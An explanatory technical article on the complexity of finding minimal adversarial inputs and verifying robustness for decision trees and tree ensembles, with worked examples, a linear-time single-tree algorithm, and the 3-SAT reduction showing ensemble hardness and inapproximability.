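# The computational complexity of finding adversarial inputs and checking robustness for decision trees and tree ensembles

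## The two questions and how their difficulty is measured

A decision tree classifies an input by comparing its features, one at a time, with fixed thresholds. A single tree is easy to read but often not very accurate, so practitioners usually combine many trees into an ensemble. A random forest's prediction is decided by a vote among its trees, while a boosted model adds up the numbers its trees output. Such ensembles are standard tools for tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and each column is a feature.

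Like neural networks, tree ensembles can change their prediction when the input changes very little. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) measured how large a change was needed to fool several kinds of model on a handwritten-digit task. The tree ensembles were consistently the most brittle, more so than a deep neural network, although their accuracy was competitive. This raises two questions about any given input. How small a change can flip the predicted class? And is it possible to prove that no change below a certain size will flip it?

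### Trees, scores and classes

Each internal node of a tree holds one feature and one threshold. An input goes left if its value for that feature is at or below the threshold and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. The ensemble's score for an input is the sum of the numbers at the leaves it reaches, one per tree. The class is positive if the score is above zero and negative otherwise. A random forest fits this description if its leaves hold +1 and −1, since the sign of the sum is then the majority vote.

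Take a lender with two features, yearly income x₁ in tens of thousands of dollars and savings x₂ in thousands, and an ensemble of two trees. Tree A first tests whether x₁ ≤ 4. If not, its output is +2. If so, it tests whether x₂ ≤ 4, and the output is −4 for low savings and −1 otherwise. Tree B outputs −1 when x₁ is above 6, −2 when x₁ is at or below 1, and +2 in between. (A dip at high incomes is odd, but fitted trees do contain such kinks.)

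| Income x₁ | Savings x₂ | Tree A | Tree B | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | up to 4 | −4 | −2 | −6 | refuse |
| up to 1 | above 4 | −1 | −2 | −3 | refuse |
| above 1, up to 4 | up to 4 | −4 | +2 | −2 | refuse |
| above 1, up to 4 | above 4 | −1 | +2 | +1 | grant |
| above 4, up to 6 | any | +2 | +2 | +4 | grant |
| above 6 | any | +2 | −1 | +1 | grant |

An applicant at (5, 6) gets +2 from each tree and receives the loan. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box with sides parallel to the axes, called a leaf box, because each test on the path to the leaf splits on a single feature. Each row of the table also describes a box, the overlap of one leaf box from each tree.

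### The smallest change, and the yes/no version

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, write r* for the size of the minimal adversarial perturbation:

r* = the minimum of ‖δ‖ over all changes δ such that class(x + δ) ≠ class(x).

The bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. Four norms are common in this literature. L0 is the number of features changed, L1 the total change across features, L2 the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ the largest change to any one feature. Kantchelian and colleagues treat the norm as a measure of the attacker's effort, as when a spammer tries to get past a filter while changing the message as little as possible.

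The choice of norm can change which adversarial input is nearest. The applicant loses the loan if income alone falls from 5 to 1. This change has size 1 in L0, because it alters one feature, and size 4 in the other three norms. The applicant also loses the loan if income falls from 5 to 4 and savings fall from 6 to 4. That change has size 2 in L0, 3 in L1, √5 (about 2.24) in L2 and 2 in L∞. The first change is therefore smaller in L0, where r* is 1, and the second is smaller in L1, L2 and L∞, where r* is 3, √5 and 2. With yes/no features, the L1 size is the number of altered features, as in L0, the L2 size is the square root of that number, and every change has size 1 in L∞.

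Complexity theory works mostly with yes/no problems, so researchers usually fix a radius ε and ask the evasion question, whether some input within distance ε of x receives a different class from x. In the complementary problem, the robustness check, they ask whether every input within that distance receives the same class as x.

Computing r* and answering the evasion question are about equally hard. In one direction this is obvious. Anyone who knows r* can answer "yes" for every ε above it and "no" for every ε below it. (At exactly ε = r* the answer depends on a detail. An input moving down need only reach a threshold, while one moving up must go slightly past it, in which case r* is a limit that changes approach without attaining.)

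Conversely, a binary search can find r* from a few yes/no answers. Under L∞, the distance from x to a box is the largest gap between them on any feature, and every side of a box lies at some threshold. Hence r* must equal the distance between x's value on some feature and one of that feature's thresholds. In the example, the only candidates are 1, 2 and 4. The answer to the evasion question is yes at ε = 3 and no at ε = 1.5, so r* = 2. An ensemble of 500 trees with 100 splits each has at most 50,000 candidate distances, so 16 questions are enough to find r*.

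For L0, the candidates are the whole numbers up to the number of features. L1 and L2 have many more candidates because gaps on different features add up, but the search still ends quickly. If every number in the problem has k decimal places, each L1 distance is a whole multiple of 10⁻ᵏ and each squared L2 distance is a whole multiple of 10⁻²ᵏ, so the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of digits.

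### Polynomial time, NP and reductions

Theorists measure running time against the size of the input, n, which is the number of symbols needed to write the problem down. Here the input includes every split, threshold and leaf value in the ensemble, together with x and ε. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. The class P consists of the yes/no problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2006) formally defines a step using the Turing machine, an abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, too many steps for any computer to finish. Some results on trees use finer measures. Parameterized complexity tracks how running time depends on one chosen quantity, such as the number of trees. Pseudo-polynomial time is polynomial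 in the values of the numbers in the input rather than in their number of digits.

NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, though the proof may be much harder to find. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, compare this to a Sudoku, which can take an hour to fill in but seconds to check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Checking the friendships in a given list of 300 names is routine, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying all the groups.

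A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another. Suppose a fast program finds large groups of mutual strangers in a network. The same program can find 300 mutual friends if it is run on a new network that links exactly those pairs who are not friends in the original. Finding mutual strangers is therefore at least as hard as finding mutual friends. To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a problem already known to be hard into the new one, not the reverse.

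A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Tens of thousands of problems have this property, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for them all and prove that P = NP. As of December 2026, nobody has settled whether P = NP, but most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the probability of this at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

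An NP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, but NP-completeness does not determine how far beyond polynomial the running time must go. Many researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical conditions, takes time exponential in its number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm that takes less than exponential time, though it is not known to be polynomial. The practical effect seems to be nil so far, at least for a similar algorithm from OpenAI. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

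### Why fragility is easier to prove than robustness

An adversarial input is a short proof that a prediction is not robust. For example, to check that the applicant at (5, 6) is within L∞ distance 2 of a refusal, we can measure the distance to the point (4, 4) and evaluate both trees there. Kantchelian and colleagues observe that scoring an input takes time at most proportional to the size of the model, so this check is fast. The proof is short because each feature can either keep its value or move to a threshold (or just past one). The evasion question is therefore in NP.

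A "yes" answer to the robustness check has no comparable witness, because showing that nobody within 1.5 of (5, 6) is refused requires accounting for every point in a square. Grouping the points by the leaves they reach makes the task finite, but not necessarily small. For example, 100 trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, about 10⁹⁰, though many of them correspond to no possible input. A "no" answer does have a short proof, which is the adversarial input. Problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs make up the class coNP, and the hardest among them are coNP-complete.

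This difference hardly affects running time. An algorithm that answers one question also answers the other, with "yes" and "no" swapped, so either both have polynomial-time algorithms or neither does. But the difference greatly affects how easily someone can prove the answer. A critic can convince a regulator that a model is fragile by showing a single adversarial input. Where the robustness check is coNP-complete, some robust inputs have no short proof of robustness unless NP and coNP are equal, which most theorists doubt.

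*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) treats the two questions as separate problems. It studies explanations of a model's predictions, mainly for yes/no features. One of its problems is to decide whether changing at most d features can flip the class, which is the evasion question in L0. Another is to decide whether the class stays the same when some features keep their values and the rest vary freely, which is a robustness check with unlimited changes to the free features. For tree ensembles, the first problem is NP-complete and the second is coNP-complete. For a single tree, both take polynomial time.

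Much of the literature uses the term "NP-complete" less carefully. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, define verification as deciding whether every point within ε keeps its class, and call that problem NP-complete. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) also calls "robustness verification" NP-complete. Chen and colleagues apply the term to computing r*, which isn't a yes/no problem; the usual term there is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP. These differences don't affect the conclusions about running time. In these papers, "NP-complete verification" means that the evasion question is NP-complete, and it follows that the robustness check is coNP-complete.

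### Verifiers and attacks

A complete verifier always answers the robustness check correctly if it has enough time. Combined with the binary search above, it yields r* exactly. Because complete verifiers can take very long, researchers also build verifiers that are sound but incomplete. When such a verifier returns "robust", the input is robust, but it may miss some robust inputs. A "robust" result at radius ε shows that r* ≥ ε. Attacks search for adversarial inputs, and the distance to any they find is an upper bound on r*.

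One fast incomplete method, which Chen and colleagues mention as a special case of their own, bounds each tree separately and then adds the bounds. For the applicant at (5, 6) with L∞ radius 1.5, the lowest output tree A can reach is −1, at an income of 4 or less, and the lowest tree B can reach is also −1, at an income above 6. The total is −2, so the method cannot certify the input. But no applicant can have both incomes at once, and the lowest score within the radius is actually +1. At radius 1, the income cannot exceed 6, so the bound rises to −1 + 2 = +1 and the method proves that r* ≥ 1. An attack that lowers only the income finds a refusal at distance 4, which proves that r* ≤ 4. The true value is 2.

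Wang and colleagues stress that a failed attack does not prove robustness, because a better attack might have succeeded. They point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked good against weaker ones. The share of robust rows in a test set is at least the share that a sound verifier certifies and at most the share that survives an attack.

### Worst cases and full knowledge

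All the hardness results for these problems concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, they rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that handles every ensemble, including contrived ones that no training procedure would produce. Kantchelian and colleagues allow that the ensembles people train may be easy to evade, and their exact method, which uses a general-purpose optimisation solver, ran in acceptable time on the models they tried. Fortnow likewise argues that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers for NP-complete problems that work well on the cases people care about.

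The results also assume full access to the model, including every threshold and leaf value. Kantchelian and colleagues deliberately set no limit on what the attacker knows, because they wanted to measure the robustness of the model itself rather than the ignorance of a particular attacker. An attacker who can only submit inputs and see the resulting classes has a different problem, and Chen and colleagues note that some attacks designed for neural networks work on trees under those conditions. Hardness does not protect a model, because an attacker can use any adversarial input that is close enough and does not need the closest one.

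## A single tree: the smallest change in linear time

For a single decision tree, r* is easy to compute exactly. The tree's leaf boxes cover the whole input space without overlapping, and every input in a leaf box gets the same class. So r* is the smallest distance from x to a leaf box of another class. Chen and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds it in one pass over the tree.

### Passing boxes down the tree

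The algorithm starts at the root with a box that contains every input, so each feature's interval runs from −∞ to ∞. Suppose a node tests whether feature t is at or below a threshold η. Each child gets a copy of the node's box in which only the interval for feature t can change. The left child's interval ends at η, unless it already ended lower, and the right child's starts at η, unless it already started higher. If a child's interval becomes empty because this test contradicts an earlier one on the same path, no input can reach that child and the algorithm skips it.

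At each leaf, the algorithm compares x with the box one feature at a time. If the leaf's interval for feature t runs from l to r, the gap on that feature is

- 0 if x_t lies in the interval,
- l − x_t if x_t is too low,
- x_t − r if x_t is too high.

Chen and colleagues measure distance in L∞, so the distance to a leaf's box is the largest of these gaps. The smallest distance to a leaf of another class is r*.

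An example tree tests x₁ ≤ 0.5 at its root, x₂ ≤ 0.55 at the left child and x₂ ≤ 0.45 at the right child. Both lower leaves (small x₂) have class A, and both upper leaves have class B. The input is (0.3, 0.2), which reaches the lower left leaf.

| Leaf | Class | Change needed | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lower left | A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| upper left | B | (0, 0.35) | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
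| lower right | A | (0.2, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| upper right | B | (0.2, 0.25) | 2 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

r* is 0.25, the L∞ distance from the input to the upper right leaf. The lower right leaf is closer, but it doesn't count because it has the same class as the input.

A successful change must be larger than r*, though it can be arbitrarily close to it, because each interval includes its upper end but not its lower end, so x₂ has to rise above 0.45. If a feature takes only whole numbers, "above 4" means at least 5, so the gap should extend to the next permitted value.

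### From O(nd) to O(n)

A box has one interval per feature, so copying it or measuring the distance to it takes about d steps for d features. For a tree with n nodes, the total is at most a constant multiple of n × d steps, written O(nd). A tree with 2,000 nodes and 50 features needs on the order of 100,000 steps.

Most of this work is unnecessary, because each split changes only one interval. The faster version by Chen and colleagues keeps a single box in memory, changing one interval at each split on the way down and restoring it on the way back up. It also updates the distance at each split. Gaps can only grow as intervals shrink on the way down, so the new distance is the larger of the old distance and the new gap on the tested feature. Each node takes a constant number of steps regardless of the number of features, so the total falls to O(n).

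In the example, the distance is 0 at the root and at its left child, because 0.3 ≤ 0.5. The upper left leaf adds a gap of 0.35 on x₂, and since it has class B, 0.35 becomes the best distance so far. At the root's right child the gap on x₁ is 0.2. The distance is still 0.2 at the lower right leaf, which has class A, and rises to 0.25 at the upper right leaf, which replaces 0.35 as the best. (The best distance has to start at infinity. The published pseudocode starts it at 0, which would make every answer 0.)

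The same pass also checks robustness. If every leaf of another class is more than ε away, the input is robust at radius ε, and anyone can confirm this by recomputing the distances. A proof of robustness for one tree is therefore no longer than the tree itself. This depends on the tree having only as many regions as leaves, which no longer holds once trees are combined.

### Other norms

Wang and colleagues extended the method to every Lp norm, including L0. To find the point of a box nearest to x, keep each feature that already lies in its interval and move each of the others to the nearer end. This makes every gap as small as possible at once, so the same point is nearest in every norm. Only the last step changes, where the algorithm measures the size of the gaps in the chosen norm. (In L0, a feature that sits exactly on an excluded lower end also counts as changed, although its gap is zero.)

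Wang and colleagues give the running time as O(dn), but the shortcut of updating the distance at each step instead of recomputing it works here too. In L1, for example, the algorithm subtracts the tested feature's old contribution to the distance and adds the new one.

The nearest point within a leaf is the same in every norm, but the nearest leaf may differ. In the table, the nearest leaf of class B is the upper left one in L0 and L1, and the upper right one in L2 and L∞. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) states in a corollary that L1 and squared L2 always give the same solution for an ordinary tree. This is true within each leaf, but the example shows that it is false for the tree as a whole.

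### Working upwards from the leaves

When every feature is yes/no, there is another linear-time method that also works on some models more compact than trees. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compute a number m(u) for each node u. It is the fewest features of x that have to flip for the path from u to end in a class other than x's. At a leaf, m is 0 if the class differs from x's and infinite if it is the same. At a node that tests feature i, with child u₀ for "no" and child u₁ for "yes",

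m(u) = the smaller of m(u₀) + [xᵢ = 1] and m(u₁) + [xᵢ = 0],

where a bracket is worth 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Following the branch that agrees with x is free, and following the other costs one flip. The value at the root is r* in L0.

The method applies to free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. No path tests a feature twice. For example, a paper is accepted if at least two of three referees vote yes. A diagram tests the votes in order, and the two paths on which the first two referees disagree meet at a single node for the third. If all three vote yes, m is 1 at that shared node. The second referee's vote is tested at two nodes, and m is 1 at the node reached when the first vote is no and 2 at the node reached when it is yes. At the root, both branches give a total of 2, so two votes have to change for the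 paper to be rejected.

Sharing can save much space. A diagram that decides whether an odd number of 30 features are "yes" needs only 59 test nodes, while a tree for the same rule needs 2³⁰ leaves, more than a billion. Listing the paths would take far too long, but the upward method visits each node once, because the smallest number of flips needed to finish from a node doesn't depend on how a path got there. The method needs the ban on repeated tests because, if a path could test a feature twice, it might count one flip twice or combine a "yes" and a "no" for the same feature.

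For neural networks with the common ReLU activation, Barceló and colleagues showed that the same question is NP-complete.

### Trees with linear splits

Some trees split on weighted sums of features, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. The region of a leaf is then a polyhedron whose faces can lie at any angle, and adjusting each feature separately no longer finds the nearest point. For example, moving from (0.3, 0.2) to the region x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 requires a total increase of 0.5 in the two features. In both L2 and L∞, the nearest point is reached by increasing each feature by 0.25, which gives a distance of about 0.35 in L2 and 0.25 in L∞. In L1, the distance is 0.5 however the increase is divided between the features.

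Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada still go through the leaves one by one, but solve a small optimisation problem in each. For L1 and L∞ it is a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. For L2 it is a convex quadratic program. Both kinds of program can be solved in polynomial time, so r* remains easy to compute in these norms.

L0 is an exception. Finding the solution with the fewest non-zero entries to a system of linear equations is NP-hard, and one path of a tree can encode such a system with two linear splits per equation. An algorithm that found the smallest L0 change from the all-zero input would therefore find that solution.

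Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada wanted to tell people the smallest change that would have altered a decision about them, such as a refused loan. This is formally the same problem as finding the nearest adversarial input. Across six datasets, the exact method's average time per input ranged from 2 milliseconds to about 0.8 seconds for trees with linear splits, and never exceeded 0.14 seconds for ordinary trees. They also ran Feature Tweaking, an earlier method whose inventors had claimed it was optimal for a single tree. On breast-cancer data, its changes had an average L2 size of 0.36, against 0.13 for the exact method, and on census data it found a valid change for only 28% of the inputs.

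A categorical feature such as occupation is usually encoded as one yes/no feature per category, with exactly one set to "yes". For an ordinary tree, the algorithm can try each category in turn, separately from the other features. Linear splits can combine categories with other features, in which case the problem in each leaf becomes a mixed-integer program, which is NP-hard in general. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada expect standard solvers to handle many practical cases, since such data usually have few categories.

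### When only some inputs are possible

The smallest change may be impossible in practice. In one of Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's census examples, the nearest input with a predicted income above $50,000 had a different race and native country. Rules about single features, such as keeping race fixed or stopping age from falling, are easy to add by shortening that feature's interval in every leaf box. A linear rule that relates continuous features, such as "years of employment cannot exceed age", adds a face to every leaf region, and the optimisation methods for linear splits can handle it.

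If arbitrary logical rules determine which inputs are permitted, the problem can be hard even for a tree with one split, because finding a permitted input of the other class can be hard. For example, a tree might split only on a yes/no feature s, giving class A when s is "no" and class B when s is "yes". The rules can be any list of logical conditions on the other features that must hold whenever s is "yes". Every input with s = "no" is then permitted, but a permitted input of class B exists only if some setting of the other features meets all the conditions. Deciding whether such a setting exists is NP-complete.

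*On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers* (Cooper and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives a general form of this argument for explanations of positive decisions. Explaining such a decision under constraints is the same as explaining it without constraints for a classifier that also accepts every input the constraints forbid. The constraints in effect become part of the model, so complicated constraints make the model complicated even if the tree is simple.

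*Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) locates the boundary more precisely. It treats each test in the tree as a yes/no condition and considers the problem of changing the fewest conditions. This can be solved in polynomial time if every constraint among the conditions involves only two of them, as with the constraints that numerical thresholds create, such as "an income above 40 is also above 30". It works because moving to a leaf forces certain further changes, which may force others, and everything else can stay as it was because the original input already satisfied the constraints.

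The problem becomes NP-hard under Horn constraints, which include rules of the form "these conditions cannot all hold together", even for the one-split tree. Suppose the other features stand for people and are all set to "yes", while s is set to "no". Given a list of pairs of people, the constraints forbid s and both members of any listed pair from being "yes" together. To reach class B, s has to become "yes", so at least one person from every pair has to become "no". Finding the fewest such people is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. Finding the nearest permitted input of class B is therefore hard, although finding some permitted input of that class is easy.

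### The smallest guarantee

A closely related question is which features to hold fixed so that the class stays the same however the others vary. This is hard for a single tree even without constraints. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set of features an abductive explanation, and a set of features that can be changed to flip the class a contrastive explanation.

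The difference is easier to see if we list, for each leaf of another class, the features whose values keep x out of that leaf. In the two-feature example, the list is {x₂} for the upper left leaf and {x₁, x₂} for the upper right leaf. To reach a leaf, we have to change every feature on its list, so the shortest list gives the smallest change in L0. To guarantee the class, we have to block all of these leaves, so the fixed features must include at least one from each list. Fixing x₂ at 0.2 is enough here, because the class is then A whatever the value of x₁. In a large tree, however, a few features that block one group of leaves may block none of the leaves in another group.

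Barceló and colleagues proved that, for a single decision tree, deciding whether fixing at most k features of an input can guarantee its class is NP-complete. They reduced from dominating set on directed graphs without cycles, the problem of finding at most k vertices such that every other vertex has an arrow from one of them. Their tree has one yes/no feature per vertex, and the input is all "yes". For each vertex, the tree has a leaf of the other class that an input reaches only if that vertex and all the vertices with arrows into it are "no". Blocking that leaf requires fixing the vertex or one with an arrow into it, so the sets that guarantee the class are exactly the dominating sets.

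A guarantee with no superfluous features may be larger than the smallest guarantee, but it is much easier to find. The algorithm starts with every feature fixed and releases them one at a time, fixing a feature again if releasing it would let the class change. Each check takes one pass over the leaves. This method fails for weaker guarantees, where the fixed features need only preserve the class with at least a chosen probability. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that finding even one such guarantee with no superfluous features takes more than polynomial time unless P = NP.

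## A general ensemble: the reduction from satisfiability

Finding r* for an ensemble is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. Kantchelian and colleagues proved this by turning any such list into an ensemble whose score is positive only for inputs that meet every condition.

### 3-SAT

The conditions concern variables that are each true or false. A literal is a variable, such as x₁, or its negation, ¬x₁, which is true when x₁ is false. A clause joins three literals with "or" (written ∨), so it is false only when all three are false. A formula joins clauses with "and" (written ∧). An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment.

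An example with three variables and three clauses is

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃).

With 1 for true and 0 for false, the first clause fails only at (0, 1, 0), the second only at (1, 0, 0) and the third only at (1, 1, 1). The other five assignments satisfy the formula.

### One tree per clause

The ensemble has one feature per variable, and a value above 0.5 stands for "true". Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables one after another. If a test shows that a literal is true, the path ends there at a leaf with value +1. The only path on which all three literals are false ends at a leaf with value −m, where m is the number of clauses.

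In the example, m is 3. The tree for the second clause, ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃, first tests whether x₁ > 0.5. If not, ¬x₁ is true and the output is +1. If so, the tree tests whether x₂ > 0.5, and a "yes" again gives +1. After a "no" it tests whether x₃ > 0.5, and the output is +1 for "yes" and −3 for "no". The three trees give these scores:

| (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
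| (0, 0, 0) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |

The input (1, 0, 0) scores −1 because the second clause is false there. Changing x₂ to 1 makes that clause true without making another one false, and the score rises to 3.

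The same holds for any formula. If an assignment satisfies all m clauses, every tree outputs +1 and the score is m. If a clause is false, its tree outputs −m and the other trees add at most m − 1, so the score is at most −1. If the leaf for a false clause held −1 instead of −m, the assignment (1, 0, 0) in the example would score +1 and receive the positive class despite its false clause.

So the ensemble has a positive input exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, and a program that could quickly find positive inputs for every ensemble would quickly solve 3-SAT. The translation is fast because each clause needs only three splits and four leaves. A formula with 1,000 clauses gives 1,000 trees with three levels of splits, which is not unusually large, since one of the models that Kantchelian and colleagues trained to recognise digits had 1,000 trees of depth 4. Scoring an input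 is also fast, so deciding whether an ensemble has a positive input is NP-complete, even for trees of depth two.

Each tree in the construction is easy to handle on its own. Three of its four leaves have value +1, and the linear-time algorithm for a single tree finds the nearest of them. But a positive score requires the input to reach a +1 leaf in every tree. There are 3ᵐ ways to choose one such leaf per tree, and no input can reach all the chosen leaves if they require some feature to be above 0.5 in one tree and below it in another.

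The proof also works without a leaf of −m, in a random forest where every tree has one vote. Each clause tree votes +1 if its clause is true and −1 if it is false, and m − 1 added trees always vote −1. The total is +1 if all m clauses are true and at most −1 otherwise. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) uses a reduction of this kind for majority votes to study the problem of finding the smallest single tree that reproduces an ensemble exactly. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, that tree is a single leaf that predicts "false", so finding it is NP-hard too.

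### From any input to a nearby input

The proof by Kantchelian and colleagues concerns whether a positive input exists anywhere. The evasion question also specifies a starting input and a radius, so the reduction has to supply both.

We can easily find a starting input with a negative score by picking any clause, setting its variables so that all three literals are false, and setting every other variable to 0. (We first delete any clause that contains both a variable and its negation, because it can never be false.) In the example, the second clause gives (1, 0, 0). This input doesn't help to solve the formula, because we can construct it whether or not a satisfying assignment exists.

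Every assignment is within L∞ distance 1 of the starting input, so with ε = 1 the answer to the evasion question is "yes" exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For a formula with n variables, the same holds with ε = √n in L2 and ε = n in L1 and L0.

The problem is still hard under L∞, even though the set of permitted inputs is then a box, like the region of a leaf. Each feature can vary independently within its interval, just as each variable of a 3-SAT formula can be set independently to true or false, so the box contains all 2ⁿ assignments.

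The evasion question is NP-complete at every positive radius in L1, L2 and L∞, however small, because the starting input can be next to every threshold. For a radius ε > 0, the starting input can use 0.5 − ε/(2n) for "false" and 0.5 + ε/(2n) for "true". With 100 variables and ε = 0.01, these values are 0.49995 and 0.50005. Moving one feature across its threshold changes it by about ε/(2n), so moving all n features changes the input by about ε/2 in L1, and by no more than that in L2 or L∞.

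This argument requires an input that is close to many thresholds at once, and a typical row in a dataset may not be. Large ensembles do have many thresholds, though. A thousand trees of depth 4 can have 15,000 splits, or about 19 on average for each of the 784 pixels in the digit task of Kantchelian and colleagues.

L0 is different because it ignores the size of each change, so starting next to a threshold makes no difference. A small L0 radius does make the problem easier. If at most k features may change, we can try every set of k features and every combination of intervals between their thresholds. This takes polynomial time for a fixed k, but the exponent grows with k. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose just five of 784 pixels.

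For k = 1, Kantchelian and colleagues found a much faster method than trying each value separately. It goes down each tree while recording which feature would have to change to reach the current node, and abandons a branch as soon as a second feature would have to change. Combining the results from all the trees gives the best single change in time O(s log s), where s is the total number of splits. Their fast attack repeatedly makes the best single change until the class flips. It finds good adversarial inputs, but not necessarily the closest ones.

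The starting input is robust at radius ε exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so a short proof of its robustness would also be a short proof that the formula cannot be satisfied.

### Approximating r*

We can learn little from the construction so far about whether estimating r* within a factor of two, or even ten, is easier than computing it exactly. When the formula has no satisfying assignment, the ensemble has no positive input, so r* is infinite, and the difficulty is in finding any adversarial input rather than a close one.

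In practice, finding some input of the other class is usually trivial, because the training data contain examples of both classes. *Very Fast, Approximate Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Forests* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023) uses this to quickly find changes to an input that change its class. In the paper's experiments, random forests with only a handful of trees divided the input space into more than a million regions, so the method searches only the regions that contain at least one data point. There are never more of these than data points, and for ordinary trees the search took less than a second even in the largest experiments. The distance it finds is an upper bound on r*, but the nearest adversarial input may be in a region without data.

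A small addition to the ensemble shows that no fast method can guarantee a good estimate, even when an adversarial input is already known. The addition is a new feature, z, which is 0 in the starting input, and a new test at the root of every clause tree, z > R, where R is a large number. If z > R, the tree outputs +1. Otherwise, the input continues to the clause's three tests as before.

Raising z above R now makes every tree output +1, so the ensemble always has a positive input at distance R. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, there is also a much closer one, which leaves z alone and moves the other features to that assignment. If it has none, raising z is the only way to change the class. When the other features start at 0 or 1, the possible values of r* are as follows, for n variables and R above n/2:

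| Norm | Satisfying assignment exists | No satisfying assignment |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.5 | R |
| L2 | at most √n/2 | R |
| L1 | at most n/2 | R |
| L0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a polynomial-time attack always found an adversarial input at most c times as far away as the nearest one. We could then choose R larger than cn/2. If a satisfying assignment existed, the attack would find an input at distance at most cn/2, and otherwise the distance would be at least R. Comparing the distance with R would therefore solve 3-SAT. For example, with 100 variables and c = 1,000, we could set R to 60,000. The distance would be at most 50,000 if the formula were satisfiable and at least 60,000 if it were not.

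The same applies to a sound verifier whose lower bound on r* is always at least r*/c. Its bound is at most n/2 if a satisfying assignment exists, and at least R/c, which is more than n/2, if none does. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time attack or verifier is guaranteed to approximate r* within any fixed factor in L1, L2 or L∞. Running both on the same input may still show that r* is between, say, 0.10 and 0.11, but they cannot guarantee a narrow range for every ensemble.

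Approximation is also hard for factors that grow exponentially with the size of the formula, because R can be about 2 to the power n². A number that size has about n² binary digits, so it can be written in polynomial time.

Removing a single tree can change r* abruptly. In a formula with all eight possible clauses on three variables, each assignment makes exactly one clause false, so every input with z at or below R scores 7 − 8 = −1. With R = 1,000, r* is 1,000. If we delete one tree, other than the one whose clause is false at the starting input, the assignment that made its clause false now scores 7, and r* in L∞ falls to 0.5.

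The argument also doesn't depend on a feature with an enormous range. We can keep every feature between 0 and 1 by putting the threshold for z at 0.5 and starting the other features within 10⁻¹⁰ of their thresholds. With 1,000 variables, r* in L1 is either at most about 10⁻⁷ or exactly 0.5, so the two cases differ by a factor of at least about five million. 64-bit numbers are precise enough for this, but not for the exponential factors.

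L0 needs a different construction because raising z counts as one change however large R is. We can replace z with K new yes/no features, all initially "no". Each tree tests them in turn and outputs +1 if all K are "yes". Any "no" leads to a copy of the clause's tests. Changing the class takes at most n changes if a satisfying assignment exists and K changes if not. If K is larger than cn, approximating the minimum number of changes within a factor of c is therefore NP-hard. The added tests make the trees much deeper.

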